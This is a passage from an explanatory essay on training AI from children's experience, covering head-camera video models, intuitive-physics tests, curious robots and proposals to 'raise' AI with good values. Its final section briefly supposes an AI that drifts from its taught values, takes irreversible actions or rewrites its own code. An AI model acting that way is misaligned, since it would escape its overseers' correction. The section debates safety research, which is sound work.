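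Many of the pairs were misleading. In one frame, Sam is looking at a shape sorter while a parent says, "You like the string." The model therefore had to learn from averages across many pairs. It used contrastive learning, increasing the similarity between its representations of a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and reducing the similarity when they came from different moments. A single mismatch teaches the model something false, but if people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view than when it isn't, the correct link gradually becomes stronger than the others.

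Given a word and four pictures, the trained model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The learning method was fairly general and did not include a rule that words tend to name whole objects, an assumption some psychologists think infants make. So a child's experience contains enough information to link some common words to objects without that assumption.

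The model had several advantages over Sam. It received transcripts, so it did not need to find the words in the sound. The researchers also tested it mainly on nouns for things a camera can see, rather than on words such as "because", which a picture cannot show. But it received only about 1% of what Sam experienced, and it could not touch a ball, ask for one or see where his mother was pointing.

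A larger experiment in 2026 was less encouraging. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained models on 863 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings that *The BabyView dataset* (2024) describes as coming from 31 families, mostly in the United States. They began by measuring how often people talk about what the child can see. An existing model scored the similarity between each utterance and the frame that went with it. The researchers then shuffled the utterances and scored the false pairs. If P is the distribution of scores for the real pairs and Q the distribution for the shuffled ones, their alignment measure is

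A = JSD(P ‖ Q),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. It is 0 if real and shuffled pairs have the same scores and 1 if the scores do not overlap at all.

Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on BabyView and on three other collections of similar size. One was a contrastive model that worked much like Vong's, and the other was a captioning model that learned to describe pictures. The researchers then used a new test, Machine-DevBench, to check whether each model understood nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. The test used words from each model's own training data, and random guessing would score 50%.

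| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView: children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D: adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| HowTo: instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| COCO-MC: photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on BabyView did little better than guessing. Models that other developers had trained on web-scale data scored between 79% and 93%, so it is possible for a model to do well on the test.

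Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to poor alignment. They tested this by retraining the contrastive model on COCO-MC with some of the captions attached to the wrong photographs. The model scored 66.5% with every caption in place, 65.9% with a quarter of them moved, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters and 48.8% with all of them moved. This is good evidence that alignment matters. But even with three-quarters of its captions misplaced, the model did much better than the one trained on BabyView. Either people talk about what is in front of a child less than a quarter of the time, which the alignment scores make plausible, or something else about the videos also hinders learning. For example, head-camera pictures are often blurred, and the average utterance in BabyView is only five words long.

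The poor result does not contradict the earlier one, because the tests were very different. Sam's model had to recognise common objects, many of them in familiar surroundings, while Machine-DevBench includes rare words, grammar and cartoon images. Together, the results suggest that current methods can extract a small vocabulary of common nouns from head-camera video, but not a general grasp of what people are talking about.

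A text network trained only on transcripts of BabyView's speech scored 72% on tests of grammar and word use, where guessing gives 50%. This fits the BabyLM results. Training it together with the pictures lowered its score to 71%, and the corresponding network's score in the captioning model fell from 59% to 55%. Sight and language mostly did not help each other in these models, although many psychologists expect them to.

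Children may cope better because they use cues that the models don't. A parent who says "Shall we go and see Grandma?" while the child looks at a shoe is talking about the near future, but a model that pairs each sentence with the frame of the same moment will wrongly link the sentence to the shoe. Lin and colleagues suggest that better models would track what people refer to over longer periods, and would use gaze, pointing and the effects of actions. They have set up a competition on the problem, the *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, which lets entrants train on BabyView "and nothing else", so they can't start from a network already trained on web data. An entry that closed much of the gap under these rules would show that the data was adequate and the methods were at fault. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a separate contest with a similar purpose.

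### Learning how objects move

The same videos were much more useful to a model that did not use the words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a world model at Stanford on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of waking life. The team included Michael Frank, a psychologist who also worked on EgoBabyVLM.

The model, BabyZWM, learns by comparing two frames of video taken between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It sees all of the first frame, f₁, but only a tenth of the second, f₂. Each frame has 1,024 small square patches, so about 100 of them are visible in the second. The network Ψ fills in the rest, and training reduces the average value of

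‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, visible patches of f₂)‖²,

the squared difference between the real second frame and the predicted one.

If a hand pushes a cup across a table between the two frames, the first frame shows what the cup looks like, and the few visible patches of the second show where parts of it have gone. To fill in the other patches correctly, the network has to predict that the whole cup moved and the table stayed still. It therefore learns to separate what things look like from how they move.

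After training, the researchers get answers from the network by making a small change to its input and comparing its predictions with and without the change. To find the outline of a cup in a photograph, they shift one patch of the cup and have the network predict the next frame. Every pixel that moves with the patch probably belongs to the cup. To judge which of two points is further away, they give the network two views from slightly different positions, like those from a person's two eyes, and compare how far each point shifts. The network needs no labelled examples for either task.

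BabyZWM judged relative depth correctly more than 90% of the time. It was competitive with systems trained with labels to follow points through real video, though slightly worse than them on computer-generated scenes. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a new test of simple physics, such as whether an object falls when a hand removes its support. The standard version of V-JEPA2, a leading video model, also did well on the physics test, but the version that Aw and colleagues trained on BabyView did not. Whether children's video was enough to learn these skills therefore depended on the learning method.

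To make the training more like one child's life, the team then used 132 hours of video from a single child, aged nine to 30 months. The model did about as well on most tasks. The team also showed it the videos in order of the child's age, in a single pass, shuffling them only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Performance stayed about the same, even though many neural networks forget old material when they learn new material in sequence. As with BabyLM, following a child's order of experience brought no obvious advantage.

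Part of the success comes from what the researchers built in. The network performed substantially worse when they hid equal shares of both frames, so that it no longer had to focus on motion. The researchers also wrote the procedures for shifting a patch and comparing the predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution might have wired something similar into the infant brain. The experiment does not test this possibility, in which the contents of the world model would come from experience and the methods for using it would be innate.

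The skills are also narrow. BabyZWM has no words and no categories such as "animal" or "food". It compares two frames less than half a second apart, so it can't keep track of a toy that goes behind a sofa, which most infants can do before their first birthday. The researchers also didn't test children on the same tasks. They assumed that people would do very well, and compared the model with specialised computer systems. Depth perception appeared early in training and the ability to pick out whole objects came late, but Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects the difficulty of the particular tests.

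### Eight children, a thousand days

BabyView combines short recordings of many children. A Princeton team led by Uri Hasson instead set out to record nearly everything that a few children heard. The team installed cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 homes, most of them in New Jersey, and ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). Between February 2022 and May 2025 they collected about 1.18 million hours of raw recordings of 17 infants, counting every device separately. Parents could have recordings deleted, and did so 101 times, removing 297 hours in total. At 18, each child may ask to have their whole collection deleted.

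For their learning experiment, Raviv and colleagues used recordings of eight of the children. Software identified the speech near each child, totaling 1,900 to 6,600 hours, or 6 to 27 million words. The researchers then trained a separate model on each child's recordings. They released the work as a preprint in March 2026, and Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in November, in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, that *Science* had published it.

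Each model starts untrained, with random weights. Its encoder divides the sound into 20-millisecond steps and learns to sort them into 512 categories. Its decoder learns to predict the next category from the ones before it. When the decoder can reliably predict a whole sequence, such as the sounds of "banana", the model stores that sequence in a dictionary.

The model receives speech in the order the child heard it. It starts at a simulated age of two months with two hours of speech a day, rising to eight hours a day by 14 months. Each day ends with a sleep-like replay of speech the model has already received, mostly from recent days. Every week, the researchers test the model on speech from the following week.

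The researchers report the most detail on a child they call Coral. By about 15 months, her model could distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. The exception, the sound in the middle of "measure", was too rare in her home. The researchers counted a word as learned once the decoder had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. By 24 months, the model had learned thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard checklist psychologists use to track children's vocabulary. Results were similar in the other seven homes, where the models distinguished 36 to 38 speech sounds each.

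The method did not work without replay. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, but a single pass through each day's speech taught her model very little. Increasing this to five times the day's amount was still not enough. The model needed 25 to 30 times the day's amount, and more than that made little difference. Raviv and colleagues relate this to evidence that sleep helps infants retain and generalise the meanings of new words.

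The result supports the general idea that a learner with limited experience has to reuse it, but it is weaker evidence about sleep. The model trains on each day's eight hours of speech 25 times, which amounts to eight hours of new speech and 192 hours of replay. To match that, a toddler who slept for 12 hours would have to replay speech at 16 times its normal speed all night. Replay also lets the model adjust its weights many more times, and Raviv and colleagues found separately that it learned faster when they made more adjustments per hour. Neural networks usually need many small steps to learn, so the model may have failed without replay simply because it had taken too few. A brain that could learn more from each experience might need much less repetition.

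The amount of speech also mattered. With 10% of the daily recordings, Coral's model learned none of the words on the checklist by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about 90% as many as with all of them. The model needed more data to learn rarer words. With half of the recordings, it learned only 19% of the total vocabulary it learned from the full set. Earlier experiments that used an hour or two of video a week may therefore have underestimated what ordinary learning methods can get from a child's environment.

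The most striking claim is that each model's vocabulary grew at nearly the same rate as the corresponding child's. On average, model and child reached the same milestones within 22 days of each other. This is much less impressive once one knows how the researchers chose the settings. They adjusted three of them separately for each child. They set the number of weight adjustments per hour using

S = H × X × U,

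where H is the hours of speech the child had heard by the age at which he or she understood 50 words, X is the number of exposures each day, and U is the number of adjustments per hour of speech. They chose U so that S, the total number of adjustments by that age, came to about 100,000. They picked X from 25, 30, 35 and 40 according to which best matched the child's progress. Finally, they timed an increase in the decoder's rate of learning to the age at which the child knew about half the words on the checklist. The models then reached half the checklist at close to the right age, largely because the researchers had used that age to set them up.

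Some of the comparison data was also estimated. After 16 months, parents no longer reported which words their children understood, so the researchers extended those curves. They also extended the curves of three models that had too little speech to cover the whole period. Better evidence comes from results that the researchers did not fit. The models tended to learn nouns in the same order as the children, and the same design worked in eight households.

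The audio used to train the models also differed from what the children heard. The original recordings were full of echoes, background noise and people talking over each other. The researchers transcribed the speech and had a text-to-speech program read the transcripts aloud, using eight clear female voices for each home, one of them matched to the mother's. This removed the background noise, but also the rise and fall of a parent's real voice, which helps infants find where words begin and end. The transcription and text-to-speech programs had been trained on far more speech than any child hears. A model trained on the raw sound might need much more data, or might fail.

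Learning a word means different things for the child and the model. When a parent ticks "ball" on the checklist, the child probably looks for a ball on hearing the word. Coral's model could predict the sounds of "ball" from the sounds before them, but it had never been shown a ball and could not have picked one out. It learned the forms of words. Vong's model learned what some words refer to, but the transcripts it was trained on already supplied the forms. No model has yet learned both from the unprocessed sights and sounds of one child's life.

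### From a toddler's skills to a way of building AI

A model that succeeds at one of these tasks shows that a child's experience contains enough information for a learner of that kind to acquire a particular skill. Some psychologists have argued that children's input is too poor and noisy for them to learn language or physics without a lot of inborn knowledge. That argument is now harder to make for speech sounds, common nouns and the motion of objects. The question is still open for most of grammar when it is learned from sound, as children learn it, and for understanding other people.

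A model's failure to learn from these recordings proves less than a success would. Children learn what words mean from the kind of everyday experience that BabyView records, so the near-chance scores in EgoBabyVLM must be due to something missing from the models or from the recordings. A head camera does not record touch or taste, and it covers only a few hours a week.

Even perfect success would not show that children learn in the same way, since researchers chose these procedures mainly because they work on computers. Aw and colleagues looked for a closer connection and found that the layers of BabyZWM predict activity in the visual areas of human and monkey brains, with earlier layers corresponding to earlier areas. But networks trained in different ways show a similar pattern, so this does little to show that children learn by their method in particular. A stronger test would check whether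 children fail in the same ways as the models. For instance, if replay explains how infants learn words, infants who miss their naps should have particular trouble with words they have heard only a few times, as the models did with too little replay.

Sam's interests also shaped the recordings. His camera pointed wherever he turned his head, so the video reflects what he chose to look at, and his parents spoke to him partly about things that had caught his attention. A model trained on the recordings therefore benefits from his curiosity, even though it doesn't choose what to look at. A robot that had to collect its own video would need some way of choosing where to look, and might do much worse with the same number of hours.

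Whether this work would help to build more capable AI depends on how the same methods perform with more data, and there is little evidence on that so far. When Aw and colleagues trained their model on about 7,000 hours of varied video, eight times as much as BabyView, it did only slightly better on most tests than it did with BabyView. They present this as a sign that the model learns efficiently from children's video. It could also mean that the method stops improving early, or that the tests were too easy to show a difference, since several scores were already close to the maximum.

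Developers who can train on trillions of words have little reason to adopt a method just because it works with 100 million. They would need to see it beat their existing methods at the larger scale, which none of these experiments tested. The methods could be useful much sooner where data is scarce, such as for languages with few written texts. Researchers would also need recordings that nobody has if they wanted to go beyond the skills of a toddler. The Princeton project took more than three years, stopped slightly early when its funding ran short, and still covered only the period before most children start nursery school.

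## Experiments that give models a child's starting knowledge and motives

The models trained on head-camera video received part of a child's experience, but babies also have expectations about the world from very early on, and they reach for things and babble without anyone telling them to. Some researchers have therefore changed the learner instead of the data, giving machines ready-made objects to reason about, curiosity rewards, poor eyesight or a body. Others propose giving AI an upbringing.

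### What babies expect of objects

Core knowledge is the hypothesis that infants start with a few built-in systems for objects, agents, number and space. Much of the evidence comes from the violation-of-expectation test, in which an experimenter shows infants two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measures how long they look at each. In one experiment, an object slides behind one pillar and later emerges from behind a second. In the possible version, it crosses the gap between the pillars, and in the impossible version, it never appears there. Infants of two and a half months look longer at the impossible version, which psychologists interpret as surprise.

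The test shows what infants expect but not where the expectation came from. By two and a half months, a baby has been awake for roughly 600 hours and could have learned a good deal by watching. Experiments on newly hatched chicks suggest that some knowledge of objects can be innate, though chicks, unlike human babies, have to walk and feed themselves almost at once.

Researchers can't remove a baby's core knowledge to see what happens, but they can build a machine with or without it. In the machine version of the test, a model predicts how a video will continue, and its surprise is the size of its prediction error, E. For each pair of videos, the researchers calculate

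S = E(impossible) − E(possible).

The model passes if S is positive, so guessing gives a score of 50%.

### PLATO and V-JEPA

In 2022, a DeepMind team built PLATO, a neural network that takes in video already divided into objects. An outline marks each object's pixels, and a label matches that outline from one frame to the next. PLATO compresses each object into 16 numbers and predicts how they will change, taking the other objects in the scene into account. It still has to learn how objects behave. Before training, its prediction errors were no larger for impossible events than for possible ones, even though it had the outlines.

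The team trained PLATO on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding, equal to about 52 days of continuous viewing. For the test, they made impossible videos by splicing together pieces of possible ones. Any two neighbouring frames looked normal, so a network could detect the impossible event only by using information from earlier in the video. They also trained a comparison network that represented the whole scene with one set of 128 numbers instead of a separate set for each object.

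| Concept | What a viewer should expect | PLATO | Network without objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Objects do not jump from place to place | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | Moving objects change direction only as physics allows | 73% | 69% |
| Persistence | Objects do not vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity | Objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness | Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

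The comparison network did no better than guessing on three of the five concepts, although its predictor had about four million more adjustable weights. PLATO averaged 75% with only 28 hours of training video. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that the comparison shows learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

Three years later, a team at Meta got good results without giving its network any objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, which learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It does not try to reproduce the missing pixels. An encoder f turns the visible part of the video into a summary, and a predictor p uses that to guess the summary of the hidden part. Training reduces

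‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁,

the total absolute difference between the predicted summary and the real one. Here f̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Since the network learns its own summaries, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and keep what is predictable, such as where a rolling ball is going.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. These figures are favourable because Garrido and colleagues chose how much video each model saw before its prediction to give the best score. But a network that predicts pixels had the same advantage and still did barely better than an untrained network. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model that accepts video, also did barely better than an untrained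 network when the researchers asked it which of two videos was impossible.

V-JEPA did not need a huge variety of video either. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. A baby has been awake for longer than that by two and a half months of age, but the network went through its videos about 2,000 times.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that machines can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. The evidence is good for expectations about single objects, such as that they persist and keep their shape. But V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on collisions and solidity, where objects affect one another, and PLATO's designers had built in a way to process such interactions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand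 how they interact.

Both systems depend on learning and on what their designers built in. PLATO's designers supplied the objects and left the physics to be learned. V-JEPA's designers supplied neither, but they chose a learning method that allowed something like objects to emerge. The failure of the pixel-predicting network suggests that this choice mattered. The useful part of a baby's inheritance might therefore be a good learning method rather than knowledge about objects, and the method would also take up less room in the genome. Neither system can show whether babies inherit the method or the knowledge.

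### When the test gets harder

V-JEPA's best result has not carried over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests similar principles in detailed virtual environments, with shadows and moving cameras. Most models score about 50%, while people are nearly perfect.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether video from a child's point of view helps a model learn intuitive physics. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 96% for people. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. Neither the child's point of view nor several thousand times as much video made a noticeable difference.

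Su and colleagues suspect the models lack information about action. A child who turns her head knows she caused the scene to shift, whereas a model trained on her video has to infer this from the pixels. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, since none of the models could act. The scoring may also be partly responsible. The models' surprise followed nearly the same course in the possible and impossible videos, so small random differences could decide the result.

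A model's surprise is normally averaged over the whole picture, so the model can pass because of an irrelevant difference in the background. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured surprise only there. An early version of V-JEPA trained on BabyView got 66 of 150 pairs right on the usual measure, but in 19 of those its surprise was no higher at the violation itself. In another 24 pairs, averaging hid a correct response. Agreement between the two measures did not rise steadily with training. They agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, about 59% after 12,000 steps and about 89% again at the end, after 83,250 steps.

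Xu and Cai used DeepMind's test videos, which allows a rough comparison with PLATO. A large V-JEPA model trained on about two million videos scored 68% on continuity with the usual measure and 73% with the local one, against PLATO's 89%. On directional inertia, where PLATO scored 73%, all four V-JEPA models they tested scored below 50%. PLATO had a considerable advantage because it had trained on videos from the same simulator, but these results give no reason to think that V-JEPA has made built-in objects unnecessary.

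The kind of violation in a test also matters. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that learns from pixels and whose measured surprise rises when an object teleports, in three simple simulated environments. When an object jumps in full view, the next frame is hard for almost any model to predict. The splicing in DeepMind's videos rules out this shortcut, so success on them is better evidence that a model keeps track of objects.

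### Machine Common Sense

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried to organise this work around infant development. Its Machine Common Sense program, announced in 2018, asked some of its teams for systems that matched what children know about objects, agents and places by 18 months. In some tests, a system watched a scene and rated how surprising it was. In others, it controlled a figure in a simulated room and had to find a ball, sometimes after seeing someone hide it.

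Tests of how systems expect agents to behave came from experiments with babies. In one, a moving shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. Babies tend to expect the shape to go to the same object rather than the same spot, as if it wanted that object. Another test checks whether a system expects an agent to take a direct route once a barrier is removed.

MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that an entry led by Vikash Mansinghka succeeded 98% of the time on a series of tasks matched to infant milestones. It combined a neural network with Bayesian inverse planning, which works backwards from what an agent does to what it probably wants:

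P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a figure is equally likely to want a ball or a cube, and it steps to the left. If it would take that step 90% of the time when it wanted the ball and 30% of the time when it wanted the cube, the probability that it wants the ball rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. After a few more steps, the system can assign one goal a probability close to 100%.

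This is the strongest result for building in core knowledge, but it is narrow. The designers built in the assumption that agents have goals and choose sensible ways to reach them, which is much of what tests of this kind check for in babies. The score therefore shows that those assumptions are enough to pass such tests, but not that the system could learn from there to speak, use tools or understand a joke, as a child with the same assumptions does. Tenenbaum, who presented the result, said there was still a long way to go.

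### Paying a robot to be curious

Babies who know what to expect of objects still need a motive to learn more. Programmers can imitate that motive with an intrinsic reward, which the learner gives itself whether or not it completes a task. In the simplest version, the learner predicts what it will see after an action and receives a reward equal to its prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what it sees. It therefore seeks out situations it can't yet predict. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and it moves on to something new.

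The weakness of this method is that some things never become predictable. A robot rewarded for prediction error might watch television static forever. A better reward is information gain, the amount by which an observation changes what the learner believes. Once the robot has learned that static is random, watching more of it doesn't change the robot's beliefs, so it gets no further reward.

*Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) reviews a decade of work on curious robots. In one experiment, a single curiosity system led a robot to learn to move objects with its legs and head and to make sounds to get another robot to answer, although nobody had programmed it to value either activity.

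*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, connects curiosity with language. The researchers built a simulated robot resembling a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a camera of only 16 × 16 pixels. It had to obey commands such as "push red pillar left". Six actions, six colours and five objects give 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60 of them, and the researchers used the other 120 to test whether it had learned what the separate words meant. Whenever the robot achieved any goal, even the wrong one, a tutor's voice named what it had done.

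The robot learned to maximise

information gain + task reward + randomness of movement.

Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much an observation changes the robot's beliefs. Herald Business, reporting on the study's publication in *Science Advances* in 2026, describes the reward as points for being surprised. This is close, but a reward for surprise could also reward the robot for staring at static.

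After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with a curiosity reward carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, while robots without it managed 41%. When Tinker and colleagues trained the second group for another 60,000 rounds, it reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed, but the robots could generalise without it. They did best when the curiosity reward covered the tutor's voice as well as sight, touch and the position of the arm, which encouraged them to perform actions that had a name.

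Vocabulary size made an even bigger difference. With a smaller vocabulary of four actions, four colours and three objects, success on untrained commands fell to 29%. Tinker and colleagues infer that a richer set of combinations makes it easier to learn each word's separate meaning. But the smaller vocabulary also left only 16 commands for training, so the robots may simply have had too few examples.

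The study's other well-known result is a U-shaped learning curve. Many English-speaking children say "went", then switch to "goed" when they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". To test for a similar pattern, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. "Watch magenta pillar" now meant going near the green pole, and "be near green pole" meant watching the magenta pillar. Nine of ten robots did fairly well on these exceptions at first, got worse as they learned the general meanings of the words, and then recovered. None of the ten robots trained without exceptions showed the dip. At the end, success on the exceptions averaged 51% and ranged from 5% to 90%.

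The researchers also saw the change inside the network. Midway through training, the robot's internal code for "watch magenta pillar" lay among the codes for other "watch" commands, and by the end it had moved to the "be near" group. This fits well with how psychologists explain "goed". But the U-shaped curve is weak evidence that curiosity matters, because neural networks without bodies or curiosity produced the same kind of curve on English past tenses in the 1980s and 1990s. The curve seems to come from learning a rule and its exceptions in the same network.

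The robots also needed far more practice than a child. They made 60,000 attempts at 60 commands, or about 1,000 per command. Tinker and colleagues point out that their robots started without the months of looking, grasping and social contact that a baby has before its first words, and could not ask for help. Curiosity was the only one of a child's motives that the robots had, whereas in the design by Dupoux and colleagues it would be one of several signals that System M uses.

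### Whether it helps to start small

Children also start with weaker memories and duller senses than adults, and some researchers think these limits help them learn. Jeffrey Elman argued this in 1993 using a small network that predicted the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences contained clauses inside other clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", where the subject of "see" is "boys", not the nearer noun "dogs".

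Elman's network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complicated ones. It also succeeded with the full language when he wiped its memory every few words at first and less often later. A short memory hides the structure of long sentences, so the network learns short patterns first and can build on them later. If children work the same way, growing up slowly is part of how they learn, and it would be a mistake for an engineer to give a machine an adult's memory from the start.

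In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found the opposite. Their networks learned similar languages from full-complexity sentences, without a simplified stage. When they made the language more like English by adding constraints of meaning, such as which nouns can go with which verbs, starting small made the results worse. These constraints help a network identify which words belong together across a long clause, but only if it receives long sentences.

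Rohde and Plaut's result has held up better than Elman's. Most attempts in the BabyLM Challenge to order text from easy to hard brought no clear benefit, and developers of large language models generally train them with their full memory from early on. Elman's experiment still shows that a limit can help a network that would otherwise get stuck, but whether it helps depends on the network and the data.

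The case that immature senses help learning is stronger. Newborns' vision is blurred and has little colour. Researchers working with Pawan Sinha at MIT have studied children in India who were born with cataracts and had surgery years later, so they skipped this stage. These children have lasting difficulty with some kinds of recognition, including recognising objects in black-and-white pictures. Neural networks trained on colour images from the start have similar trouble with greyscale images, but networks trained on greyscale images first and colour images later have less.

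In 2025, Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues extended this idea to several aspects of immature vision at once. They gradually increased the sharpness, contrast and colour of a network's training images, based on measurements of human vision from birth to adulthood. Image networks usually rely heavily on texture, so they may label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", where most people would say "cat". The networks trained this way relied much more on shape and were better at recognising distorted images.

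These results are consistent with Rohde and Plaut's. A conventional network can also learn to label photographs, so learning can succeed without an immature start. The blur changes which features the network comes to depend on, because early in training it hides fine texture but leaves overall shape visible. Developers might get some of the same benefit by mixing blurred and sharp images throughout training. Only a direct comparison with that method can show whether the benefit depends on the childlike order.

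### Robots with bodies

Developmental robotics began from the assumption that a mind like a human's has to grow through moving, touching and dealing with people, whereas Turing thought a thinking machine could do without a body. The best-known early project was Cog, which Rodney Brooks's group at MIT started in 1993. Cog had a head, a torso and arms of roughly human proportions. The group hoped it would pass through something like an infant's stages, with each skill making the next easier to learn.

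Cog learned to turn its eyes towards moving things and to reach for what it saw. It could also turn a crank and play with a Slinky, using simple circuits that adjusted to the rhythm of the movement. In a later experiment, Giorgio Metta and Paul Fitzpatrick had the robot poke objects on a table. Whatever moved when the arm touched it was probably a single object, so Cog could find an object's outline without anyone marking it. BabyZWM, the Stanford world model, finds outlines in much the same way, but it predicts a movement instead of causing one. When the project ended in the early 2000s, Cog had a collection of separate skills, well short of a toddler's abilities.

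In 2004, a European project began developing the iCub, a robot about the size of a three-year-old. It has 53 motors, and anyone can use its designs. The aim was again to study how thinking develops through action, but this time with a standard robot so that laboratories could build on each other's work. Several dozen iCubs now exist, and researchers have used them to study crawling, grasping, balance and language.

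Anthony Morse, Linda Smith and colleagues used the iCub robot to show how a body can help with learning words. They taught it names for objects that it had seen in particular places. The robot could link a name to an absent object because it associated both with the posture it used to look at the object's location. The model predicted that a change of posture, such as from sitting to standing, would disrupt this kind of learning, and experiments with infants confirmed this. This was a success for psychology, because the robot led to a finding about infants that no one had been looking for.

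Developmental robotics has achieved much less as a way of building general AI. No robot has developed from simple reflexes to a young child's general abilities. That may be because the idea is wrong, but it may also be because motors wear out, robots learn only in real time and each laboratory has only a few. Cog and most iCub experiments also used much weaker learning methods than those available now. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a body would help a modern learner. It does show that a body and a developmental plan are not enough, and language models have since acquired many abilities without either.

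### Raising an AI like a child

If an AI had a child's starting point, its developers could try to bring it up well, which people have long suggested as a way to make AI safe. They argue that most children grow up to care about others, so an AI raised by a loving family might too.

The current version of the idea, called model raising, uses training text in place of a family. Aydin and colleagues argue that a language model already absorbs whatever values are in its pre-training data, and that good values added afterwards remain superficial. They propose training text written in the first person, in which even a novel would be introduced with a line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." They think that tying skills and values to the same "I" might make it harder for the model to use a skill in a way that conflicts with its values. The text would also include social interaction and would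 connect facts to the situations in which someone encountered them.

Steven Byrnes objects that a childhood works only on a learner with human drives. Some chimpanzees and wolves raised affectionately in people's homes later badly injured the people who raised them. Byrnes also imagines a chess program in a robot body that wanders through a family's house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. It would learn nothing about kindness, even though it lived in the same home as a human child. Children play with others because they want to, and that desire comes from their brains rather than their home.

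The point also applies to language models. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a model trained only to predict what it hears will say it when a person in that situation probably would. If its designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help with prediction. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how human social instincts arise in the brain and then build suitable versions into AI. David Jilk and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2017, followed by a loving upbringing. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work once the instincts were in place, though he doubts it would have to be so literal.

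Defenders of upbringing reply that the designer may not have to add much. A model trained on human writing already has many human concepts and ways of responding, although it has never had a body. Several such models could learn together in a shared environment, where each would predict better with information from the others. A model that misled the others would lose their help, so honesty could develop without anyone programming it in. Byrnes answers that this is no longer a childhood, because the models behave like people as a result of imitating an enormous amount of human text, which no child does. He adds that a model trained only to predict has no reason to seek out helpful companions unless someone gives it that motive.

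Byrnes is right about a literal childhood, because the same environment affects different learners very differently. The experiments with curious robots illustrate this on a small scale, since adding one term to the reward changed how the robots explored the same simulated room. But his objection is less damaging to model raising, which relies on imitation rather than on a model's response to affection. Byrnes himself credits imitation with making language models seem human. It is uncertain whether imitating a character with good values gives a model motives that persist under pressure, as a decent person's usually do.

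There is some early evidence on the first-person part of the proposal. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested several ways of presenting the same sentences to three small language models, including as the model's own replies in a conversation and as entries in a record of its own thoughts. The thought record changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about beliefs by 6 to 8 points less than the replies did. So writing a text in the first person is not enough for the full effect, and it may matter more that the model produces the words itself. However, the experiment adjusted models that were already trained, whereas Aydin and colleagues want to use the first person throughout pre-training.

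The values a raised model has acquired are also hard to check, because they are spread through its weights. Drechsler and Plump propose adding written rules with priorities. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life (priority 100), and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness (priority 50). Their program compares the options from the highest priority down and chooses the lie, without a special exception for attackers. If two options break the same rules, it reports that it can't decide, and a teacher can use the case as a new lesson. But the program has to be told that an answer endangers a life. Recognising this in an ordinary conversation would still depend on the model's judgement.

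Byrnes also doubts that a good childhood would be enough for an AI that keeps learning. Adults who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them and adopt others that suit them better. He expects an AI that kept learning after release to change in the same way, settling into whatever behaviour its drives and surroundings favoured. He accepts that early experience can have lasting effects, as it did for children who grew up in severely neglectful Romanian orphanages. It could matter even more for an AI that could take irreversible actions or rewrite its own code while it still had its childhood values.

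## How leading AI systems were built and how they compare with children

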